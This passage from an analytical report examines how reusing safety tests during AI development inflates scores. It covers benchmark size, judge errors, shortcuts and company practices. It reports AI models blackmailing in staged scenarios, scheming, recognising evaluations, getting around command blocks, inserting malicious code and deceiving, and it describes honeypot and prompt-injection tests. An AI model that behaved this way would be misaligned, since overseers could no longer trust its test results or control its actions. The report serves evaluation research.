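Gallego's models also received more useful information. They saw the speed and correctness for every configuration, and their programs could check which configuration they were running on. In the main experiment by Bertran and colleagues, explorers saw only a total score or a single bit. When the explorers could read the examples, they overfitted too.

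Choosing the configurations from a larger range would make them harder to recognise. Gallego proved that if a program treats at most *L* configurations as special cases, the expected inflation of its score is at most

2σ*L*√(μ/*N*)

where *N* is the number of scored configurations, drawn at random, σ is the most that a special case can change the score, and μ is the probability of the most likely configuration. If there are 100,000 equally likely sizes, a handful of special cases gains almost nothing. The limit does not cover programs whose general strategy happens to suit the scored data, which accounted for three of the 16 failures.

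The two experiments also measured different things. Bertran and colleagues compared validation scores with scores on held-out examples from the same source, so a gap would have indicated overfitting. Gallego's held-out configurations were deliberately unlike the scored ones, so his 30 percent failure rate reflects both adaptive overfitting and distribution shift.

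## Do the same protections apply to safety tests?

Most of the protections that limited overfitting on ordinary benchmarks are weaker for safety tests. Safety tests are often small and count rare failures, which developers can read and write training data to correct. Developers also tend to claim an absolute violation rate rather than a place in a ranking. In theory, each of these makes adaptive overfitting more likely or more harmful. How much happens in practice is unknown, because a search of research papers found no study that isolates adaptive overfitting in a safety test. The closest studies gave models reworded or newly written safety prompts. Some found much larger drops than on the rebuilt image tests, but changes in wording probably explain most of them.

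### Small tests and rare failures

The AI agents that Bertran and colleagues studied overfitted little on thousands of validation examples, while Gallego's models often overfitted to about three configurations. Public safety tests fall in between. StrongREJECT and HarmBench, two common sets of harmful requests, have 313 and 602 prompts in the versions that *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used. AdvBench has 520, and JailbreakBench has 100. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is far larger, with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

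Even a perfect score on the smaller sets leaves room for failures. The table gives the highest true violation rate compatible with zero failures, at 95 percent confidence, for a single model fixed in advance:

| Test | Harmful prompts | Upper limit after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 3.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.6% |
| HarmBench | 602 | 0.5% |
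| AILuminate (hidden prompts) | 12,000 | 0.025% |

AILuminate's top grade requires a violation rate of at most 0.1 percent. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

These limits assume independent cases, but many of the prompts are nearly the same. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's requests were almost identical to another request in the set. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of GSM8K arithmetic problems. If AdvBench's 520 requests amount to 100 distinct ones, a perfect score gives a limit of 3 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Near-duplicates also make patching easier, since training against one failure may fix several others.

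When failures are rare, a developer can substantially change the reported failure rate by fixing a handful of cases. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of fresh requests and on 15 of the 300 requests in the test. Fixing 12 of those 15 lowers the reported rate to 1 percent. An ImageNet classifier with 75 percent accuracy makes 12,500 mistakes on 50,000 pictures, so the same relative improvement would require fixing 10,000 of them. The adaptivity gap in the safety example can't exceed five points, because the reported rate can't fall below zero, but a five-point gap would hide the model's entire failure rate.

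The judge's errors also matter more when failures are rare. AILuminate uses a group of AI models to decide which responses break its rules, and Ghosh and colleagues say these models' mistakes are the largest source of error they have observed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gave Llama Guard 3, a guard model that can serve as a judge, different wordings of a refusal. The average safety score stayed above 0.95 out of 1 for each wording, but for some prompts, rewording the refusal changed the score by more than 0.9. A developer who keeps the best-scoring model could therefore be selecting for phrases that the judge accepts.

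Most safety verdicts have only two outcomes, so they are much easier to guess than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This matters mainly for tests of monitors, which have a hidden answer key. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the hard cases as *n* in their formulas, because a developer can already answer the rest. Suppose a monitor is right on 240 of 300 transcripts and guesses on the other 60, so it makes about 30 mistakes. An attacker who combines ten random lists of answers for those 60 by majority vote, as before, would gain about eight correct answers on the test. The monitor's measured error rate would fall from 10 percent to about 7.5, even though the monitor had not improved.

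### Feedback that shows what to fix

Safety teams usually see much more than record scores. They read whole transcripts, and on a 300-case test, looking at the individual failures even once removes nearly all of the worst-case guarantee. They can then write a patch for the exact failure they saw. Short recipes also offer little protection, since a recipe of only 16 tokens has a margin of 56 points with 300 cases.

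AILuminate shows how a large test set and limited feedback can help. It gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crimes or privacy, on a five-step scale. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of the judge confidential. Suppose a developer sees only these 13 grades before building the next model. There are about 1.2 billion possible combinations of grades, so the description-length argument still gives a limit. If the next model has no violations on the 12,000 hidden prompts, its true violation rate is at most 0.2 percent, compared with 0.025 percent if the developer had seen no grades. On a 300-case test, seeing the same grades would raise the limit from 1 percent to 7.7 percent.

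Developers can learn more than the grades. They can use an offline practice test repeatedly while tuning a model, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. An online practice test uses the official judge and a random half of the full benchmark prompts. If the official test also includes those prompts, each practice run gives developers a look at half of it. MLCommons has taken some precautions against overfitting. Ghosh and colleagues describe reserve prompts for detecting it, and *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) sets out a system for refreshing the prompts and keeping them diverse enough to resist it.

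### Absolute rates instead of rankings

On the rebuilt image tests, accuracy fell but the order of the models barely changed. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a similar pattern for contamination. They compared 47 language models' results on original and reworded questions from four ordinary benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But even if every model's score is equally inflated and the ranking stays the same, a developer's claim that its model misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of cases can be false.

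AILuminate uses both relative and absolute measures. Its four lower grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to a reference system's. If overfitting halves both rates, the ratio and the grade stay the same. The top grade depends on the absolute rate, so overfitting could give a system a top grade it doesn't deserve.

Even rankings may be less reliable than they were, because contamination can differ greatly between newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) recalculated four models' scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked test example as wrong. One model's average fell by 1.3 points and another's by 16.6. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, rankings began to change noticeably when contamination favoured some models by about 16 points, though the two studies measured contamination differently.

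Safety rankings also depend heavily on the test used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, where models judge records of agents' actions. An early comparison of seven models had suggested a trade-off between these two abilities, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a developer with many metrics and few models can easily mistake chance for a pattern.

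A score can also fail to predict behaviour for reasons unrelated to reuse. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom preferred harmful advice or flattery. The models' earlier scores for resisting attempts to bypass their safety training barely correlated with how much they later exploited those users. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, predicted this exploitation in one of three settings.

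### Many ways to be the best

Safety teams usually track many metrics at once, such as violation rates for a dozen hazards, refusals of harmless requests and results from several staged scenarios. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Youssef Allouah and John Duchi (2026) show that tracking many metrics can undo the protection gained by responding only to new records. They study a leaderboard that reports the best score so far under whatever weighting of the criteria a user requests.

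Three models tested in turn might have these violation rates on two kinds of request: 10 and 90 percent for the first model, 40 and 40 percent for the second, and 90 and 10 percent for the third. With equal weights, their averages are 50, 40 and 50 percent, so the third model sets no record. But it is the best so far for a user who cares only about the second kind of request. As the number of criteria grows, many more models can be best under some weighting, and each new record reveals something about the test cases.

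In the worst case, judging models on multiple criteria can require many more test cases. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of cases needed grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of models tested. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the number of cases needed grows with √*k*, as it does when the developer can ask for an accurate score for every model. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten. Because log *k* grows so slowly, a few dozen criteria might be enough to cause √*k* growth for any realistic number of models, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The same growth occurs even if the leaderboard only names a model that is close to the best and gives no scores.

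The danger is smaller if developers compare models on one criterion at a time. The number of criteria then has to be proportional to *k*, rather than log *k*, before the penalty for reuse grows with √*k*. If a record requires an improvement of at least five points, at most 21 models can set a record on one metric, and at most 241 can do so across 12 separate metrics. But safety teams often have to weigh metrics against each other, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

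Allouah and Duchi tested the weakness on saved results from four public language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They chose two models that made different mistakes and created thousands of random "routers", each sending some prompts to one model and the rest to the other. They submitted the routers and then combined the promising ones into a final router by majority vote.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard revealed a router's overall result only if it set a new record. With many criteria, it revealed a router's result on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. They repeated each attack 250 times and checked the results on held-out cases:

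| Benchmark | Score gap, many criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, many criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

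The score gap is the largest difference in a trial between the best published score and the best held-out score, and 90 percent of trials stayed within the value shown. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out cases in any trial. Ignoring small improvements on the leaderboard helped, but less with many criteria. On HELM Capabilities, ignoring improvements of half a point or less still left false winners in 67 percent of trials with many criteria, compared with 8 percent with a single score.

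Ordinary teams don't submit 32,768 random routers, the number the researchers used on three of the benchmarks (they used 2,048 on LiveBench). Allouah and Duchi say their results don't establish how often this weakness affects ordinary development. But a safety suite with dozens of metrics does have the structure that the attack exploits. If one mix of training data does best on self-harm, another on privacy and a third on needless refusals, a team may merge all three. Merging them resembles the attack's final majority vote, and part of each mix's advantage may be luck, though nobody has measured how much.

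### Improvements too large for luck

Safety training can produce very large improvements, which reduces the concern. Suppose a model's violation rate falls from 40 to 2 percent on 300 requests. With 40 models fixed in advance, it is very unlikely that any of the measured rates is off by more than about 11 points. Choosing the model with the lowest measured rate could therefore explain little of a 38-point improvement, although it could easily turn a true rate of 4 percent into a reported 2 percent.

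Training that targets the test can still produce a large improvement. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. After an adjustment for difficulty, these models scored an average of 19 points higher on the original questions than on reworded ones. A patch for one observed failure falls between such training and a general improvement, depending on how many other requests it helps with. Developers can't write patches for specific prompts if the prompts are confidential, as in Google DeepMind's pilot, but a large improvement on prompts they have read could come from either such patches or a general improvement.

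### Reworded and newly written safety prompts

To measure adaptive overfitting directly, researchers would need fresh prompts from the same source as an old safety test, but the new prompts in the available studies also differed in wording or style. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts and 33.8 percent of the new ones. The smallest drop among the ten models was 6.5 percentage points.

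Some of these drops come from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all the new ones were harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B let most prompts through, which is the correct result only for harmless ones, so its accuracy fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent. But Young's figures imply that it caught about 22 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones, so its ability to detect harmful prompts fell little or not at all. The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, since it caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and no more than 36 percent of the new ones. Young cautions that contamination, distribution shift or overfitting to a style of prompt could each be responsible.

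Studies that reworded existing prompts had mixed results. Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and average violation rates across ten models rose from 4–11 percent to 79–88 percent. They designed their versions to expose weaknesses, so these figures don't estimate how models would perform on fresh prompts from the original source. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a median refusal rate of 94 percent on harmful requests in their usual style and 65 percent after surface rewording.

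*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 cases and found little change in failure rates. The rates for three models went from 36 to 34 percent, 70 to 64 percent and 68 to 76 percent, all within sampling noise. The benchmark was new, so model developers had had little chance to adapt to it.

Rewording can also make a test harder for models that have never seen it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. They corrected for this by subtracting an uncontaminated model's drop from the drop of the model being tested. A similar correction for a refusal test would need a model whose developers had never used the test. Without such a model, a fall in refusals from 94 to 65 percent is weak evidence of overfitting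 from reuse.

### Shortcuts in agent-safety tests

A model may also do well on a safety test by relying on a shortcut, a simple feature that happens to predict the correct answers. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) looked for shortcuts in three datasets of AI agents' actions labelled as harmful or harmless. In LinuxArena, which contains both honest work and attacks on software systems, attacks tended to use shorter commands. Scoring runs by average command length alone would rank a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest run 91 percent of the time.

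In a collection based on the AgentDojo benchmark, the name of the tool an agent was using often revealed the label. A rule that memorised the usual label for each tool had an F1 score of 0.90, a measure that combines the share of unsafe actions a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The rule's score fell to 0.50 on a type of task it had not seen. A random split of the data would have hidden this problem because both parts would have contained the same tools.

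Counting steps instead of interactions can also inflate a guard model's score. In a collection based on AgentHarm, harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7. The guard model TS-Guard had an F1 score of 0.90 when every step counted equally and 0.72 when every interaction did. It could still distinguish safe from unsafe steps, but labelling every step unsafe would have scored 0.84. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in R-Judge, where always answering "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of 21 models.

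A dataset can contain a shortcut that a guard doesn't use. To test whether guards used this one, Demirkiran and Ernstberger edited 64 recorded steps, changing either the tag around outside content or the names of the tools while trying to preserve the meaning. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard, the blocking rate fell by 8.3 percentage points after the tag change and rose by 11.5 points after the name change. Changing only the formatting lowered it by just 1.6 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, but its measured accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent with the new tags and fell to 62 percent with the new names. Neither edit had much effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. The 64 steps were not a random sample, and no independent reviewers checked that the edits preserved the meaning.

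*PRISM* (2026) found that the training and test data for a published detector of evaluation awareness overlapped, and that the wording of the examples offered a shortcut. The detector reads a model's internal activity and had a reported accuracy of 95.1 percent on held-out data. In the released data, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared in the training set. With the overlap removed, a program that only counted words still reached 96.0 percent, relying most on words such as "test" and "hypothetical". The detector's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it found anything beyond the visible words.

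Reliance on surface cues is the most likely main cause of the large drops on reworded safety prompts, because changing the wording produced them. Contamination may contribute to some of them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found only 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts in one collection of safety training data, but 196 of 1,000 prompts from another test, BeaverTails. Adaptive overfitting may also contribute, if developers repeatedly kept models that refused the familiar wording. But fresh prompts from the same source would contain the same cues, so most of that damage would appear in the distribution gap, not the adaptivity gap.

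AILuminate could allow a cleaner measurement of the adaptivity gap if its practice and hidden prompts are random halves of one collection. A developer could tune a model using the practice results while keeping the practice prompts out of the training data. The difference between the model's violation rates on the two halves would then estimate the gap.

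## How do developers use safety evaluations while a model is being trained?

AI companies run safety tests on unfinished versions of a model and use the results to decide what to change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe methods for keeping some tests separate from training. Most of these methods keep the test cases out of the training data or limit what testers tell developers, but few keep the results from everyone who makes decisions about the model.

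### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. A pseudonymous critic objected to the method the card seemed to describe. On the critic's reading, Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and used the results to guide further training. The critic inferred an unstated rule to keep training until enough of the tests passed and then release that snapshot.

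If developers release only models that pass the safety tests, every released model passes, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe. The critic described two kinds of bad model that would still be released. One recognises the tests and behaves well until its release. The other behaves well on the tested cases and badly elsewhere. The second kind can arise without any training on the tests, because a snapshot may be the first to pass by luck. It would then tend to fail other cases of the same kind, as the rejected snapshots do. For example, if 40 candidates are equally unsafe, the one with the best test score is no safer than the rest.

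The critic also pointed out that outside testers had not examined the released model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot, found high rates of scheming and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic believed that the final version would have done better on Apollo's tests. The critic replied that the company would believe this about any snapshot that had passed its own tests.

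A co-author of the assessment, replying in a personal capacity, said that it was not a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release). The main argument for releasing Opus 4 was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, whatever its inclinations. The co-author also said that the assessment relied mostly on adaptive search, in which people and automated tools look for inputs that make the model misbehave. Anthropic had not worked very hard to make the model pass and had not, for example, trained it specifically against blackmail. The researchers did not understand why the model blackmailed people in staged scenarios, and they considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix. The co-author accepted the critic's description for some routine behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests.

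The co-author also conceded that a developer using adaptive search can still overfit to the search itself. The developer can't fit a model to particular requests if the search writes new ones each time, but the search has biases, such as favouring certain kinds of scenario. If the developer keeps training until the search finds nothing, the model may behave well in the cases the search favours and still misbehave in others. Rerunning the search would not reveal this, so the damage would appear in the distribution gap instead of the adaptivity gap.

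Even insiders can find it hard to reconstruct which evaluation results influenced a model. The co-author first wrote that Anthropic had made no attempt to reduce Opus 4's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, but later retracted this and said there had been some kind of fix, probably with little effect.

### When the final test fails

The critic wanted Anthropic to hold back some evaluations, run them only on the final snapshot and use them to decide whether to release it. But the critic acknowledged that if the model failed, the company would presumably try to fix it and test it again, and the test would then have guided development. The critic suggested that developers could at least get feedback from some tests much less often than from others, and only once if all went well.

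The damage depends on what the company learns from a failure. Suppose the final test has 300 cases, a model must have no violations to pass, and the tester reports only whether it passed. The company sets a limit of five attempts in advance and stops at the first pass. Each time it builds another model, all it knows about the test is that every earlier model failed. Only one history can lead to each attempt, so the five models are effectively fixed in advance and a union bound covers them:

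5(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the true violation rate of a model that passes, compared with 1.0 percent if the company had only one attempt. Reusing the test in this way weakens the guarantee only slightly. However, engineers cannot learn what to fix from a bare "fail," and the guarantee no longer holds if they read the failed transcripts. They would need to diagnose the problem with other cases.

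### Anthropic's four steps

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues described what they call a standard process at Anthropic for fixing bad behaviour. Claude 4 was the first family of models for which the company ran a live alignment assessment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including the blackmail. The process has four steps:

1. Identify the problem and suggest a root cause.
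2. Test the suggestion with experiments, for example by training with and without a part of the training that might be responsible.
3. Try different solutions, looking for ones that generalise well to a held-out evaluation.
4. Apply the solutions to a large training run and watch for both the expected improvement and unexpected changes.

In the third step, "held out" means that the evaluation differs from the training data. Developers still use its results to choose which solutions to keep, so it acts as a validation set. The fourth step adds more results that could influence developers' choices, because monitoring a training run is useful only if someone might act on what they see. The list includes no final test on an evaluation that wasn't used to choose the solution.

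The third step protects against the crudest kind of patch, because a solution has to work on scenarios unlike the ones used in training. Anthropic has also trained two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, directly on scenarios resembling its honeypot evaluations, the kind of patch that the co-author had called too narrow for Opus 4. Kutasov and colleagues say that no other production models received this training, and that it probably fixes the symptom without addressing the underlying problem.

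Results from testing one model can also influence the training of its successor, even if the test was new to the first model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It had largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions its Claude app gives the model, and was working to address them in training for future releases.

### Which snapshot the results describe

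Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for the final snapshot, the version available to the public, unless it specifies otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company gave only to selected partners, does the same. Even when a result describes the final snapshot, the test has been reused if it was already run on earlier snapshots.

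Anthropic tested many snapshots of Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The snapshots included versions with full safety training and "helpful-only" versions without it. For its final assessment of these abilities, the company used the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

Selection here makes the model look more dangerous, so the error is on the side of caution. When a developer instead keeps the snapshot with the lowest violation rate, the same kind of luck makes the model look safer than it is.

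Three specialist teams evaluated Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities and summarised their findings in a report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the official responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, who decided what level of protection the model needed. They considered trends during training as well as the release candidates. This arrangement provides an independent check on the conclusions but does not by itself keep the results from the people who train the model.

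Anthropic introduced an earlier test for Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before widespread use inside the company, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. The first version passed and became available to staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic also describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems in its own safety processes that it found after using the model internally. Passing a one-day review is therefore limited evidence about how a model will behave over weeks of use.

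### Tests built after training

OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) how several of its alignment tests relate to the model's training. It clarified much of this in an update six days after publication.

One test uses Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model blocks commands that it considers unsafe. The test records whether the first model then tries to get around the block. A similar test uses warnings from the environment, such as an access-denied error. A third gives the model extremely hard hacking problems from the ExploitGym benchmark, along with a planted opportunity to steal the answer by attacking systems outside the assigned target, which is easier than solving the problem. A fourth puts improper instructions on a simulated message board and records whether the model follows them.

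| Test | How OpenAI built it | Failure rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | After Astra's training | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | After Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
| ExploitGym honeypot | After a real incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Repeatedly revised to provoke misbehaviour | 52% | 0% |

The first two tests did not exist while Astra was being trained, so their results could not have influenced its training. Unless OpenAI used them to choose between finished versions, adaptive overfitting can't explain Astra's improvement over Sol, the earlier model. Such tests are about as independent of development decisions as a company's own tests can be. That advantage lasts for only one model, because the developers of the next one may know the results. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI noted that it had updated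 some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

The honeypot is less independent because the same incident influenced both the test and the training. OpenAI built it after earlier OpenAI models misbehaved seriously while working on difficult ExploitGym problems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *path to astra* that it responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and strengthening its alignment training and thresholds. It says that it built no honeypot scenarios to target this test or reproduce the incident, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It also cautions that the test involves only two planted services, so a score of zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

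OpenAI adapted the message board test to the models instead of the other way round. If its testers used Sol's responses to guide their revisions, the final version would be especially good at exposing Sol's weaknesses. Part of the measured difference between the two models would then come from the test's design.

OpenAI also holds out some of its attackers, which are AI models that write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts come from an attacker that it did not use to generate training data. In its tests of longer conversations, all the attackers are held out and differ considerably from those used in training. This helps with the problem that the Opus 4 co-author raised, because a model trained against one attacker is tested against another. But holding out attackers only limits which ones generate training data, and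 does not restrict who can see the test results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on simulated, difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra never attacked systems outside the task in OpenAI's honeypot, although it had the chance. The differences between the two scenarios probably explain this gap more than any overfitting to OpenAI's test does. Astra also often considered that the institute's scenario might be simulated, so these rates may not match its behaviour in real systems.

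Apollo Research examined a near-final version of Astra for three days, so it came closer to testing the released model than it had with Opus 4. But Astra's reasoning included statements that it was being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

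### High-level feedback at Google

Google divides some of its safety testing between developers and separate teams. Its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), for an image generator, lists development evaluations, which resemble a validation set, alongside the independent assurance evaluations described earlier, which resemble a test set. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* includes the same limit on feedback from manual red teaming as the earlier card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had to meet child safety thresholds before launch.

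Even brief feedback adds up over several releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists four main Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. If the testers had used the same 300 prompts for all four, and each report had carried four bits, as in the earlier example, the developers of the fourth model would have received 12 bits from the first three reports. The margin of error would then be 14.1 percentage points, compared with 10.4 after a single report.

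Google DeepMind updates the prompts in its automated tests, which it says keeps them balanced and maintains a high standard of results. It does not mention overfitting as a reason in that passage, but new prompts would still limit how much earlier use of the tests distorts the results. The company notes that, because of these updates, readers can't compare the results directly with those in earlier model cards.

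The company also has people review the responses that its automated tests flag. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Because they review only flagged responses, they can catch false alarms but not violations that the tests missed, so their review can only make a model look safer.

One pilot keeps the test prompts hidden from Google DeepMind. Its partners include the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, and it covers only a Gemini Flash Lite model.

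### Replacing tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when nearly every new model passes it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic introduced harder safety tests with Opus 4.6 because the older ones were close to saturation. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent. Astra has already scored 99.99 percent on a newer test of whether users can override a model's higher-priority instructions.

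Saturation can result from real progress, overfitting or both. Replacing the test helps in either case, because nobody has yet looked at results from the new one. But how a developer chooses the new cases can create a different bias. OpenAI built its current main benchmarks for harmful requests around conversations in which existing models responded badly. It built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to succeed against past models.

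Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10 percent of requests, and they have half of those failures in common. A test made up entirely of the old model's failures would give the old model a violation rate of 100 percent and the new one 50 percent. The new model would seem much better, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI says that it expects older models to do worse on its jailbreak tests for this reason, and that the error rates on its main benchmarks don't represent ordinary use.

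Old tests remain useful for regression testing. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that Astra resists them. Overfitting is not a problem for this use, because OpenAI only wants to know whether the model handles those particular attacks.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests stopped a release in September 2026, although the Opus 4 critic had doubted that a company's tests would prevent it from releasing a misaligned model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

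Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 did badly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model deceived more readily than its predecessors and more often overstepped its instructions to get a task done. Jackson approves of scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

A failure on a company's own safety tests is stronger evidence of a problem than a pass is of safety. Selecting models by their test scores and training them to fix specific failures both make a pass more likely, so a model that still fails probably has a real problem.

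OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed after shelving GPT-6.1, how many versions it tested between the two, or whether it ran GPT-6.2 on the same tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 could be a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or the product of a separate training run. If the developers never studied GPT-6.1's failures, GPT-6.2's results are almost as informative as those of a first attempt. If they trained against those failures until the model passed, the tests had become validation sets.

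### One set of 32 tasks for choosing and reporting

Academic researchers sometimes disclose that they reused a test. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a model that controls a simulated household robot to avoid hazards such as leaving a stove on. They used the IS-Bench benchmark, where 110 of the 161 tasks involve safety risks. They trained on 78 of those 110 tasks and kept the other 32 for evaluation. They say they used the same 32 tasks both to choose checkpoints and to report results, with no separate development set.

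The trained model completed nine of the 32 tasks safely, compared with one before training. Even for a single model fixed in advance, nine successes are compatible with a true rate of about 15 to 45 percent. Choosing the best checkpoint makes the score more likely to be too high, but luck in that choice is very unlikely to explain the whole increase from one success to nine.

The method's advantage over the closest alternative is much less certain. A model trained only to imitate safe behaviour completed seven tasks safely, just two fewer. Lee and colleagues chose checkpoints in the same way for every method they trained, which makes the comparison fair on average, but with 32 tasks a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

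The rate of safe completion also rose on two altered versions of IS-Bench, from 5 to 36 percent when each scene had an extra object and from 5 to 47 percent when the target object was different. The main improvement therefore doesn't depend on the 32 reused tasks. The lead over imitation was again small, at 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points.

The altered sets have 147 and 138 tasks, but only 83 of the original 161 tasks stayed out of training. Unless some original tasks supplied several variants, at least 64 tasks in the first set and 55 in the second are altered versions of training tasks. The altered sets played no part in choosing checkpoints, unlike the 32 evaluation tasks, which stayed out of training.

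## Is choosing a model by a safety test as harmful as training on the test?

Choosing a model by its result on a safety test usually does less harm than training the model to pass the test. But the advantage shrinks when developers use each failure to design the next attempt, and it can disappear if their changes mostly make problems harder to detect with the test.

### Two uses of one test

When a model fails a safety test, its developer can discard it and try something else, or train it until it passes. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that these responses have very different effects. The argument, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises, has three premises:

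1. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended. Only one idea in ten works.
2. The test is right 90 percent of the time. Nine in ten aligned models pass and nine in ten misaligned models fail.
3. The test is easy to circumvent. A small change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

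Suppose the developer keeps the test out of training. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and picks another idea at random. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is aligned if it passes:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Out of 100 such models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, up from 10 percent before the test. Getting one that passes takes training between five and six models on average.

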